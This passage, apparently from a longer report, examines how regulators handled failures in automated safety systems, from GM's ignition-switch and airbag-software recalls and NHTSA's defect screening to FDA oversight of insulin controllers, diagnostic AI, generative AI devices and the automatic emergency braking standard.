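The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* rejected this account as damage control for GM. Stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and GM had lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect. The objection is strong, because engineers did not need to know anything about airbags to see the danger of a car that could lose its engine and power steering at 65 mph.

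In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger version but kept the same part number. GM's investigators later noticed that accident data differed markedly between cars built before and after the 2008 model year, but they could not explain why, because the switch appeared to be identical. The engineer told them he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and found the difference.

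By the spring of 2012, some of GM's supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could disable the airbags. A carmaker has five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA, but GM took about 20 months. Its first recall, on 7 February 2014, covered 619,122 cars, according to NHTSA's consent order (2014). Later expansions raised the total to about 2.6 million.

In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled customers. It agreed to forfeit $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after three years if GM kept to the terms. NHTSA could have fined GM at most $35 million for a related series of violations.

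### How many people died

GM linked 13 deaths to the switch when it announced the recall and had acknowledged 15 by September 2015. Its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted 124 death claims. The fund also accepted 275 injury claims, rejected 349 death claims and paid out $594.5 million (CNNMoney, 2015). It received 4,343 claims in all (Insurance Journal, 2015).

The count of 124 deaths is the best available, but it depends on who applied and what proof Feinberg accepted. It leaves out any death that nobody connected with the switch, and it may include some people who would have died even if the airbag had fired. Feinberg found that in 74% of the accepted deaths, the people in the car were partly responsible, for example because they were speeding or not wearing seat belts. Those findings don't rule out the switch as a cause, since people without seat belts have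 the most to gain from an airbag.

### Why a missing airbag looked like a correct decision

NHTSA had received complaints about the switch since 2003. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General of how the agency looks for defects, lists what NHTSA received and what its staff did.

| Date | What NHTSA learned | What its staff did |
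|---|---|---|
| **September 2003** | An Ion's engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches and "Unknown or Other" |
| **August 2005** | A Cobalt's airbags had not fired in a fatal crash, and its switch was in Accessory | Crash investigators began to study the case |
| **June 2007** | A Wisconsin state trooper's report linked the switch to missing airbags in another fatal Cobalt crash | Two employees reviewed the report without noting the link |
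| **November 2007** | A screener's proposal for an investigation listed 29 crashes and four deaths | A panel declined and did not record why |
| **April 2009** | A third fatal Cobalt crash had the same pattern | Two employees later read the findings and did not report them |
| **May 2011** | Among 22 models with possible airbag problems, the Cobalt ranked second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones | The agency still did not open an investigation |

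The Wisconsin trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving. Like Hauser, who had searched the FDA's database for broken defibrillator leads, the trooper was an outsider who saw a pattern in reports the regulator already had.

The car's event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data from around a crash, also showed that the switch had been in Accessory. NHTSA's airbag investigator noticed this but blamed the long delay between the car's first and last impacts for the airbags' failure to fire. David Friedman, NHTSA's acting head, explained the reasoning in *Statement of the Honorable David Friedman* (2014). The agency understood that airbags stayed ready to fire for up to 60 seconds after losing all power, because crashes often cut the power. It later found support for this in GM's service literature. That would have made the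 key's position irrelevant, but the Cobalt's airbag system had no power in Accessory. Many other cars apparently did not share this design, according to National Law Review.

The circumstances of the crashes also suggested that the airbags should not have fired. In the two crashes that NHTSA's investigators had studied by 2007, the cars had left the road and hit trees, which gave way and softened the crash pulse. The people who died had not been wearing seat belts and could have been out of position, which is another reason for an airbag not to fire. The panel therefore took the non-deployments for correct decisions.

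As with an ICD, an airbag's failure to act is harder to recognise than a wrong action, because it happens in a severe crash that could have killed the person anyway.

NHTSA also compared the Cobalt and Ion with similar cars. In 2007 their rates of injury crashes in which airbags did not deploy were not unusual, and by 2010 the Cobalt's rate had fallen by nearly half. This was weak evidence of safety, because most such reports can involve crashes in which the airbags should not have fired. Suppose owners of 100,000 ordinary cars report 20 crashes without airbag deployment, and in all 20 the airbags should not have fired. A defect that causes three failures would raise the count to 23, but chance often moves a count of 20 by four or five. If investigators counted only crashes in which the key was out of the Run position, they might find three in the defective model and none in the others. By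 2009 NHTSA had records of three such crashes in Cobalts.

Friedman told the Senate that GM had withheld critical information that would probably have changed the agency's approach. When NHTSA asked about several crashes, GM provided few details and invoked legal privilege. The agency did not press for more, according to its own review, quoted by Automotive Fleet. GM's secrecy only partly excuses the agency, because NHTSA had received the trooper's report five months before the panel met.

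After the panel's decision, NHTSA's head of enforcement wrote that the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". The agency assigned the screener who had prepared the proposal to monitor the problem. The screener left in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

### What carmakers and owners report

Under a law passed in 2000, carmakers must send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter. These include counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, sorted by the part of the car involved. Carmakers must also report each claim of death or injury and submit certain field reports, which describe particular failures. From 2003 to 2013, GM submitted about 2,000 death and injury reports and 15,600 field reports on the vehicles it later recalled.

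The data were plentiful but badly sorted. A car can have more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA's rules provided 24 categories. GM filed one employee's account of a knee switching off a Cobalt under engines, and a similar account about a Pontiac under electrical systems. It filed a service bulletin about the fault under steering and reported the Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed systems. An analyst who looked only at the airbag category would have missed all four.

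NHTSA did little to check the reports carmakers sent. The head of its defects office told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that it relied on an "honor system". Staff said some carmakers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and the agency took no enforcement action until the company itself reported the omission. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software could not read. Thirteen field reports from then until the end of 2013 may have described Cobalt airbags disabled by the ignition switch. Staff reviewed one of them before the recall.

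Complaints from owners were the agency's main source of information. In 2014 a single employee screened about 330 a day and spent half his time on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He passed on about a tenth for closer review. From 2013 until the recall, owners sent 926 complaints about the GM models concerned, and he passed on 27. Eleven of the 27 alleged that the front airbags had not fired, but the next screeners saw "no actionable trend" or only a "minimal hazard".

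The auditors also criticised the agency's statistics. Its staff had not worked out what their tests would show if no defect existed, so they could not tell a real trend from chance. Three screeners assigned to airbags had no training in them.

A defects office, like the machines it regulates, needs a threshold for acting. About 70% of the investigations NHTSA opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. One division chief worried that the agency would lose credibility with carmakers if its investigations repeatedly ended without recalls. But an office that mostly opens investigations it expects to end in recalls will miss defects whose early evidence is weak, as it usually is when airbags fail to deploy.

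NHTSA pointed out that it had only eight screeners, four early-warning analysts and 16 investigators for 265 million vehicles, and that its investigations had led to 1,889 recalls in ten years. It accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It began bringing its crash investigators to panel meetings and looking for ways a fault in one system could disable another. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan but had not carried it out.

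### A software test that blocked the airbags

The modules in GM's 2016 recall had power, but their software could be running a diagnostic routine, called an "oscillation test", that their supplier, Delphi, had included. According to NHTSA's *Recall Spotlight*, certain driving conditions could start this test. While it ran, the front airbags and the pretensioners, which tighten the seat belts in a crash, would not fire.

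GM said the failure could happen in rare cases when a crash followed "a specific event impacting vehicle dynamics", a phrase quoted by Fortune. GM did not identify the event in its filing with NHTSA.

A standard crash test would almost certainly have missed the fault. The laboratory pulls the car straight along a smooth track into a barrier, so nothing starts the diagnostic routine before impact. The module is in its normal state and fires the airbags, and repeating the test would give the same result. To expose the fault, engineers would have had to reproduce the movement that triggered the routine, then crash the car while the routine was still running. They would have had little reason to try this unless they already suspected the routine.

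A single crash led GM to the fault. On 17 May 2016 the company's internal safety reporting system received a report of a crash in which a 2014 Chevrolet Silverado's driver airbag had allegedly not fired. According to General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 16V-651* (2016), an investigator retrieved the data from the truck's recorder and sent them to Delphi in June. In July GM sent Delphi the recorder data from similar crashes. GM ran road tests in August, decided on a recall at the end of that month and notified NHTSA on 8 September.

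The whole process took less than four months. GM moved faster than it had with the ignition switch partly because it compared recorder data from several crashes and gave the data to the company that had supplied the software. NHTSA cannot do this for most crashes, because a recorder's data are useful only if somebody retrieves them. Police reported 5.6 million crashes in 2012, and the agency's special investigators study just over 130 a year.

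The recall covered 4.28 million vehicles worldwide, about 3.64 million of them in the United States. GM linked the fault to one death and three injuries, according to CBS News' *GM announces massive recall over air bag problem*. Dealers installed new software that prevented the oscillation test from affecting whether the airbags fired. They had to replace the module only in vehicles whose airbags had fired before.

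Some vehicles may have missed the update even though dealers had recorded it as done. In April 2017 GM's auditors found three such cases at one dealership. GM then checked service records and data from OnStar, its in-car communications service. According to General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 17V-437* (2017), about 41,000 of the 2.97 million vehicles that dealers had serviced might still have had the old software. GM recalled those vehicles again and required dealers to submit proof that the new software had loaded.

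### Control modules that the crash itself could destroy

TRW, which later became part of the German supplier ZF, sold airbag control modules to Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mitsubishi and Toyota. A chip in these modules receives signals from the crash sensors and passes on the command to fire. In a severe frontal crash, the impact can crush the sensors or their wiring and cause a short circuit. The resulting surge can travel along the sensor wire and destroy the chip before the module fires the airbags.

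The risk depends on the rest of the car's design. Some carmakers added diodes or resistors that protect the chip, and some routed the sensor wires where a crash was less likely to damage them. Fiat Chrysler, which recalled some models in 2016, had seen the failure only in vehicles with sensor wiring across the front. In 2018, Hyundai and Kia recalled the vehicles with the least protection.

In April 2019 NHTSA extended its investigation to all six carmakers and an estimated 12.3 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2019) attributes the extension to two serious crashes of recent Toyota Corollas, one of them fatal, in which the airbags had failed to fire although these cars had better-protected modules. No owner had complained to NHTSA about either crash. ZF had identified one, and the agency's staff found the other by searching websites that sell wrecked cars.

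In both cases, investigators could not read the crash data stored in the module. A surge that stops the airbags can therefore also leave investigators without their best evidence. An unreadable module is still a clue, though, because the same thing had happened in other manufacturers' cars.

Toyota issued its own recall in 2020. TRW Automotive, the supplier, reported about 3.6 million modules in the recalled Hyundai, Kia and Toyota vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18E-043*. NHTSA kept the investigation open to see whether other models would fail. Its engineers checked the major salvage auction sites every week, according to Smith's *Extended Length EA19-001* (2020).

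NHTSA closed the investigation on 19 September 2024. The agency had linked eight deaths and 14 injuries to the surges. Carmakers had recalled every model with a known failure, and NHTSA had found no failures in other models in five years of monitoring. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) states that closing the case does not mean the agency found the remaining vehicles free of defects.

The decision is defensible because differences in wiring and circuit protection physically explain why some models failed and others did not. But the two Corollas had also seemed well protected until they crashed, and NHTSA's searches could have missed other failures. The agency reserved the right to act again on the vehicles that carmakers have not recalled.

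## Insulin dosing, diagnosis and learned software at the FDA

Whereas a defibrillator decides whether to deliver a shock, an automated insulin pump decides how much of a drug to deliver, every five minutes, for as long as the patient wears it. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, which can lead to a seizure or unconsciousness, while too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Either error can kill, so designers can't make the pump safe just by having it err towards giving more insulin or less.

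### The first automated insulin pump

The FDA allowed pumps to withhold insulin automatically before it allowed them to increase it. Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, approved in 2013, could stop delivery for up to two hours if glucose fell below a set level and the wearer did not respond. In September 2016 the agency gave premarket approval to the MiniMed 670G, the first system that could also increase insulin by itself.

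The 670G works in a loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to the pump, whose algorithm compares it with a target of 120 mg/dL and adjusts the flow of insulin. Later readings show the effect. In simplified form, the algorithm computes:

insulin rate = *K* × (*E* + *S*/*T*₁ + *T*₂ × *R*) − *F*

*E* is the gap between the reading and the target, *S* is that gap accumulated over time, and *R* is how fast glucose is changing. *F* is an allowance for insulin already in the body. *K*, *T*₁ and *T*₂ are constants that set how strongly the pump reacts.

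Suppose, leaving out *S* and *F*, that *K* is 0.02 units an hour per mg/dL and *T*₂ is 60 minutes. If glucose is 180 and rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, the pump delivers 0.02 × (60 + 60), or 2.4 units an hour. If glucose is 180 and falling at the same rate, the two terms cancel and the pump delivers nothing, although glucose is well above the target. Insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to reach full effect, so an algorithm without the trend term would keep adding insulin until glucose had fallen too far.

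That delay is also why the 670G is only a "hybrid" system. A meal raises glucose faster than the pump can respond, so the wearer has to estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and have the pump deliver a dose. The algorithm also has limits on how much insulin it can deliver. If it has been at the upper limit for four hours, or the lower for two and a half, the system prompts the wearer to do a fingerprick test, because the sensor may be wrong or the tubing blocked.

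The main evidence was a study that Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published in 2016. They followed 124 people aged 14 and over, first for two weeks without automation and then for three months with it. Time in the desired glucose range rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, an increase of about 80 minutes a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.9% to 3.3%. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention participants received. It was also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Participants used the system for a total of 12,389 days, or about 34 years, without a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as nine per 100 patients a year, at 95% confidence.

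The FDA approved the system in a little over three months and required a further study once it was on sale. It also warned that the pump was unsafe for children under seven and for anyone who needed less than eight units of insulin a day. The approval was reasonable, because the patients were already giving themselves a dangerous drug by hand, often with poor results. But a trial could not show whether people would keep using the automation. When Rayhan Lal and colleagues followed patients at Stanford, about a third stopped using it within a year, often because of sensor problems.

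### Interchangeable controllers

The FDA approved the 670G as a complete system, so a better sensor or algorithm from another company could not replace Medtronic's without a new approval. The agency then created separate device types for the sensor, the pump and the controller (the software that computes the dose). In December 2019 it granted De Novo classification to Tandem's Control-IQ as the first interoperable controller. Sue Brown and colleagues had tested a system that used Control-IQ in a six-month randomised trial of 168 people. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the group using the system and stayed at 59% in the control group.

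The De Novo decision put controllers in Class II, even though they give a potentially lethal drug without anyone approving each dose. In exchange, the FDA set special controls that every later controller must meet:

- The maker needs clinical data from the people who will use the controller, and the FDA can require more data after sale.
- The maker must specify how accurate a connected sensor or pump has to be, and have a way to ensure that each one meets the specification.
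- Treatment must stay safe when the connection between devices fails and when it resumes.
- The controller must record critical events, and the maker must show in tests that people can use it safely.

In January 2023, these conditions allowed the FDA to clear a version of Loop, free software that patients had been using to build their own automated insulin systems. The version came from the non-profit company Tidepool, whose application drew on a six-month study of 558 of these patients.

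### When the dose is wrong

A system with a sound control algorithm can still give a harmful dose. In a 2023 recall, Insulet corrected a phone app for its Omnipod 5 pump. If the wearer changed a mealtime dose and typed the decimal point first, the app dropped it, so ".5" became 5 units, a tenfold overdose that can be fatal. The fault was in manual dose entry, and an automatic controller can do little about an overdose except stop adding insulin.

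In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors in the United States might read too low. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault, and it traced the sensors to one production line. A false low reading can lead a person to eat sugar or skip insulin, and a controller that receives it will cut the insulin dose. As with the broken Fidelis lead, the algorithm can work correctly but act on false input. The special controls require an accurate sensor design, but they cannot guarantee that every batch matches it.

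### A diagnosis without a doctor

An insulin controller follows equations that engineers wrote, but IDx-DR uses neural networks trained on images to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can blind people before they notice any symptoms. The FDA authorised IDx-DR through De Novo classification in April 2018. It was the first system the agency allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

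Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind it, and colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training, and the researchers did not change the software during the trial. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and its grades counted as the right answer. The results for the 819 people with usable images from both were:

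| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| **IDx-DR refers the patient** | 173 | 65 |
| **IDx-DR does not refer** | 25 | 556 |

The researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, after adjusting for how they had recruited patients. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. IDx-DR produced a result for 96% of the patients whose eyes it should have been able to grade.

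This was a harder test than the library of recorded heart rhythms used for AEDs, because it included the camera, the clinic and the people operating the equipment. It did not show that fewer patients went blind, which also depends on whether patients who are referred see a specialist.

Disease was also more common in the trial than it would be in many clinics. About 24% of the patients had more than mild retinopathy, and 73% of the referrals were correct. If only 10% of 1,000 patients had it, IDx-DR would correctly refer 87 and wrongly refer 84, so about half the referrals would be correct. That is acceptable for a screening test, because a wrong referral only leads to a visit to an eye specialist. A missed case is more serious, but a negative result comes with an instruction to return in 12 months, when another test may find the disease.

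The FDA limited the use of IDx-DR to match the evidence. The system was for adults aged 22 and over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it worked with one model of camera. Patients with blurred vision, floaters or previous eye surgery had to see a specialist instead. Pregnant women also had to see a specialist, because the disease can worsen quickly during pregnancy. IDx-DR reported only whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy and did not check for other eye diseases. The company took out malpractice insurance to cover the system's errors, since no doctor had read the image.

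### Approving changes in advance

Developers can improve learned software by training it on more data, but each new version may make different mistakes. Under the older rules, a maker that retrained its software might need a new clearance or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplement like those ICD makers file. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA authorises the plan along with the device. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress authorised them.

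Congress did so in December 2022. Under the law, a maker can change its device without a new application if the change is consistent with the authorised plan. A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance may compare its device only with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under a plan. Without this rule, small changes could accumulate across successive devices until they differed greatly from anything the agency had examined, as happened with hip implants.

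In its final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan that includes a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and how users will receive the update. If a new version fails, the maker may not release it under the plan. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

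The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an app cleared in December 2025, shows a plan in practice. Doctors use UpDoc to set an insulin plan for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the app then tells the patient how much to inject.

| Change to UpDoc | Allowed under the plan? |
|---|---|
| **Add instructions in Spanish or Mandarin** | Yes |
| **Raise the highest dose a doctor can set** | Yes |
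| **Import glucose readings from a new source** | Yes, if they exactly match readings entered by hand |
| **Add carbohydrate counting for meals** | Yes, if the core clinical decision-making stays the same |
| **Let a learned model choose the dose** | No, because the same inputs must always give the same dose |
| **Treat type 1 diabetes** | No, because this is outside the cleared use |

Every update must pass all its automated tests. But the plan is lenient in places. Carbohydrate counting gives patients a new way to get a dose wrong, and it is debatable whether software that calculates mealtime doses still has the same core decision-making. The FDA had also cleared the original app without a clinical study, relying on its similarity to an older dosing system, its software documentation and tests of whether people could use it safely.

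Plans for updating learned software need stricter statistical tests, which should compare every new version with the one the FDA authorised. If the maker of a retinal screening system could release any version whose sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below the previous version's, five updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity by ten points.

Repeatedly testing new versions on the same images can also give misleading results. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of appearing better by luck, a maker that tries 14 such versions has a 51% chance of seeing at least one apparent improvement. The plan can prevent this by requiring fresh test data or limiting the number of attempts.

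### Recalls and the evidence behind AI devices

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k) clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Few had a trial like that of IDx-DR. Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 devices in 2025 and found that the FDA's public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 (56%) and reported that none had been done for 218. Only 12 of the studies were randomised, and fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women.

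In August 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues reported on recalls among 950 AI devices. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

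These figures are a reason to demand more testing, but they do not show that the learned software caused the recalls. The FDA's list includes whole scanners that contain an AI feature, and a recall may concern another part. Large companies also sell more units, so their faults are more likely to be discovered. John Lin and colleagues, also in 2025, found 489 reports of adverse events for 691 AI devices, including 30 injuries and one death. A low count of injuries is equally hard to interpret, because a doctor may not learn for years that diagnostic software missed a tumour, and may never connect the miss with the software.

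### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

An AED's algorithm makes one decision from one kind of signal, while a chatbot based on a large language model can be asked any question and may answer the same one differently each time. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), prepared for a meeting of its advisers, the FDA pointed to a legal difficulty as well as a technical one, because it classifies devices by their intended use and the limits of that use are hard to confirm for software that can respond to almost any request.

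On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency says on its website that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it. The law firm Covington expects formal policy to take months or years.

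The FDA suggests judging a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the agency's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

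| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives information or advice** | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| **Acts alone** | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would look at what the software does regardless of its disclaimers, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. The agency might rate software for patients as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would also consider long conversations, which can begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. Software that sent everyone to hospital would also count as a failure.

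### Testing software as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency" assessment for generative AI, similar to the way medical students are assessed. Examiners test students on a sample of knowledge and skill rather than every case a doctor might meet, and then supervisors watch them treat patients. The FDA's assessment would begin with benchmarks and continue with what the agency calls clinical confirmation.

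The benchmarks would be large sets of test cases without real patients, covering up to ten abilities depending on the device. They would check, for example, whether the software:

- recognises an emergency as the patient's story unfolds;
- stays within its permitted task when a user tries to trick it;
- admits uncertainty;
- calculates doses correctly for a patient's weight and kidney function;
- gives consistent answers when someone rephrases the question;
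- performs equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy.

Makers would have to test the finished product as patients or doctors would use it. Many of these products rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained. A high score for that model would not be enough, because the maker's instructions and filters change how it behaves. The FDA also warns that a model's training data may include public benchmarks. The 1997 AED targets addressed the same problem by requiring separate recordings for design and validation, but a device maker can't easily keep test cases separate from training data it has never seen.

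Whoever grades the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The agency would expect the same if the grader were a language model.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. The maker could run the software on past patients' records, or run it alongside real care while hiding its output from staff. It could test the software with actors trained to play patients, or have clinicians judge its answers in real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. The FDA would not require such a study for every device.

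For questions with no single right answer, the agency suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician". The second standard could be too lenient, because a model may repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas mistakes vary from doctor to doctor.

Rare dangers would also remain hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, a maker would need to test it on about 3,000 emergencies without a single miss. A benchmark can include that many invented cases, but a study of real patients could seldom include enough emergencies. The FDA concedes that these studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how makers should choose the number of patients.

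### Watching the model underneath

The developer of a foundation model may change it without the device maker's agreement, and possibly without the device maker's knowledge. A similar problem arose in the AED and airbag recalls, where a supplier's component failed inside another company's product. The law firm Katten notes that device makers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own software. They could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks which contracts and technical controls would help makers detect an update.

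Developers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on a foundation model, describing its training data, its known failures in healthcare and their commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. Filing it would not authorise the model for any use, as Innolitics notes, so each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this much, and the files will be of little use if the developers of the most widely used models don't submit them.

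The first such devices may look like UpDoc. Its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared software with a language model that talks to patients. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's summary of the clearance does not mention a language model, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorised any generative AI device. These accounts are compatible if the FDA regards the fixed algorithm as the device's medical function. But even if the algorithm works perfectly, the language model could mistake "fifteen" for "fifty" and pass it the wrong number.

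### Objections to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals. One of the most detailed business responses is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but argues that the FDA has given no clear criteria for placing a device on them, so two reviewers could place similar products differently. It also fears that a small difference in position could bring a large difference in requirements, encouraging makers to design around the boundaries. The FDA could address many of these objections with more worked examples and requirements that rise gradually. Some discretion is unavoidable, though, because a rule precise enough to eliminate it would need constant revision, as NHTSA's list of child seats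 did.

The Chamber also objects to rating software as riskier simply because patients use it. An app that prepares questions for a future appointment is indeed safer than one that recommends changing a dose today, but the FDA's other axis already separates those two apps. When two apps give the same urgent advice, it matters whether the reader is qualified to question it.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of the particular tasks each device performs. A doctor who passes an exam in one subject probably has common sense in others, whereas a model with an excellent score may fail at something trivial. The list of ten abilities partly meets the objection, because makers would test those relevant to the device's use. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation at a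 law firm, considers benchmarks and clinical confirmation to be essentially the verification and validation that makers already do. She says the FDA should first have explained how makers should specify what a device with varying outputs must achieve, since the pass marks depend on that specification.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, the states license doctors. The FDA says it regulates medical devices rather than generative AI as such. That would cover software that doses or diagnoses, but it leaves unsettled how such software relates to state licensing.

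Doctors and hospitals worry about who will answer for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their products. That argument is strongest for software that acts alone, such as IDx-DR, whose maker accepted it by insuring the system. It is weaker when a doctor uses a device on patients for whom the FDA has not authorised it.

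The most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) if makers monitor their devices more closely after sale. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz replies that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

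Monitoring found faults in ICDs that trials had missed, but only after doctors had implanted thousands of the devices. A maker can withdraw or correct software within hours, without surgery, so relying on monitoring is reasonable for low-risk advice if the maker can recognise a wrong answer when it occurs. It is much less safe for a chatbot that tells people whether to seek emergency care, because someone who stays at home and dies after bad advice will not report it.

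## Automatic braking and driverless cars

Automatic emergency braking is designed to prevent a crash, whereas an airbag can help only after one has begun. Cameras or radar measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. If the driver doesn't respond to a warning, the car brakes by itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that these systems cut crashes into the vehicle in front by about half. Systems that detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

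### The 2024 braking standard

Carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking voluntarily, and in 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make it compulsory. The agency issued the rule, Standard 127, in May 2024. It gave carmakers until September 2029 to equip all new cars and light trucks, and estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
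| **A stopped or slower vehicle ahead, and the driver does not brake** | Avoid any contact at up to 50 mph |
| **The same, but the driver brakes too weakly** | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph |
| **A pedestrian in the car's path, by day or night** | Avoid any contact at up to 31–40 mph, depending on the test |
| **A steel plate on the road, or a gap between two parked cars, at 50 mph** | Add no more than 0.25 g of braking |

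The system must also brake for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, but NHTSA does not test whether it avoids a crash at those speeds.

The tests in the last row check for needless braking. They use a steel plate, which reflects radar strongly, and two parked cars, which can look like one obstacle. Unlike this rule, the airbag rule discouraged needless firing only indirectly, by setting a minimum speed for one crash test. NHTSA acknowledged that two scenarios could not cover everything that might cause needless braking, such as shadows, bridges or a car turning off the road ahead.

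The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, objected mainly to the ban on any contact at high speeds. It called the requirement practically impossible with available technology and predicted that cars would brake so early that drivers behind would run into them. The Alliance preferred the European approach, under which a car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to about 25 mph but only has to slow down at higher speeds.

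The objection has a basis in physics. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so it must start braking when it is *v*/(2*a*) seconds from the obstacle. At 0.8 g, which is hard braking, that is about 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.4 seconds at 50 mph. If a driver needs one second to steer around the obstacle, a car at 25 mph that waits until the last moment to brake is already too close for the driver to swerve, so braking is almost certainly right. At 50 mph, the car must brake to stop in time while the driver can still swerve and may be about to.

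In NHTSA's tests of recent models, a Toyota Corolla avoided the vehicle ahead every time, which proves that a production car can meet that part of the standard on a track. The Alliance's stronger point concerned how often a car tuned to do so would brake needlessly in a year of ordinary traffic, which these tests can't measure.

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA made small corrections to the rule, including one to a pedestrian test, and denied the industry's other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, and in January 2025 NHTSA delayed the amended version's effective date. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that carmakers still did not know whether, when or in what form the rule would take effect.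 Because Congress ordered a braking standard, NHTSA can probably relax this one but not simply go without one.

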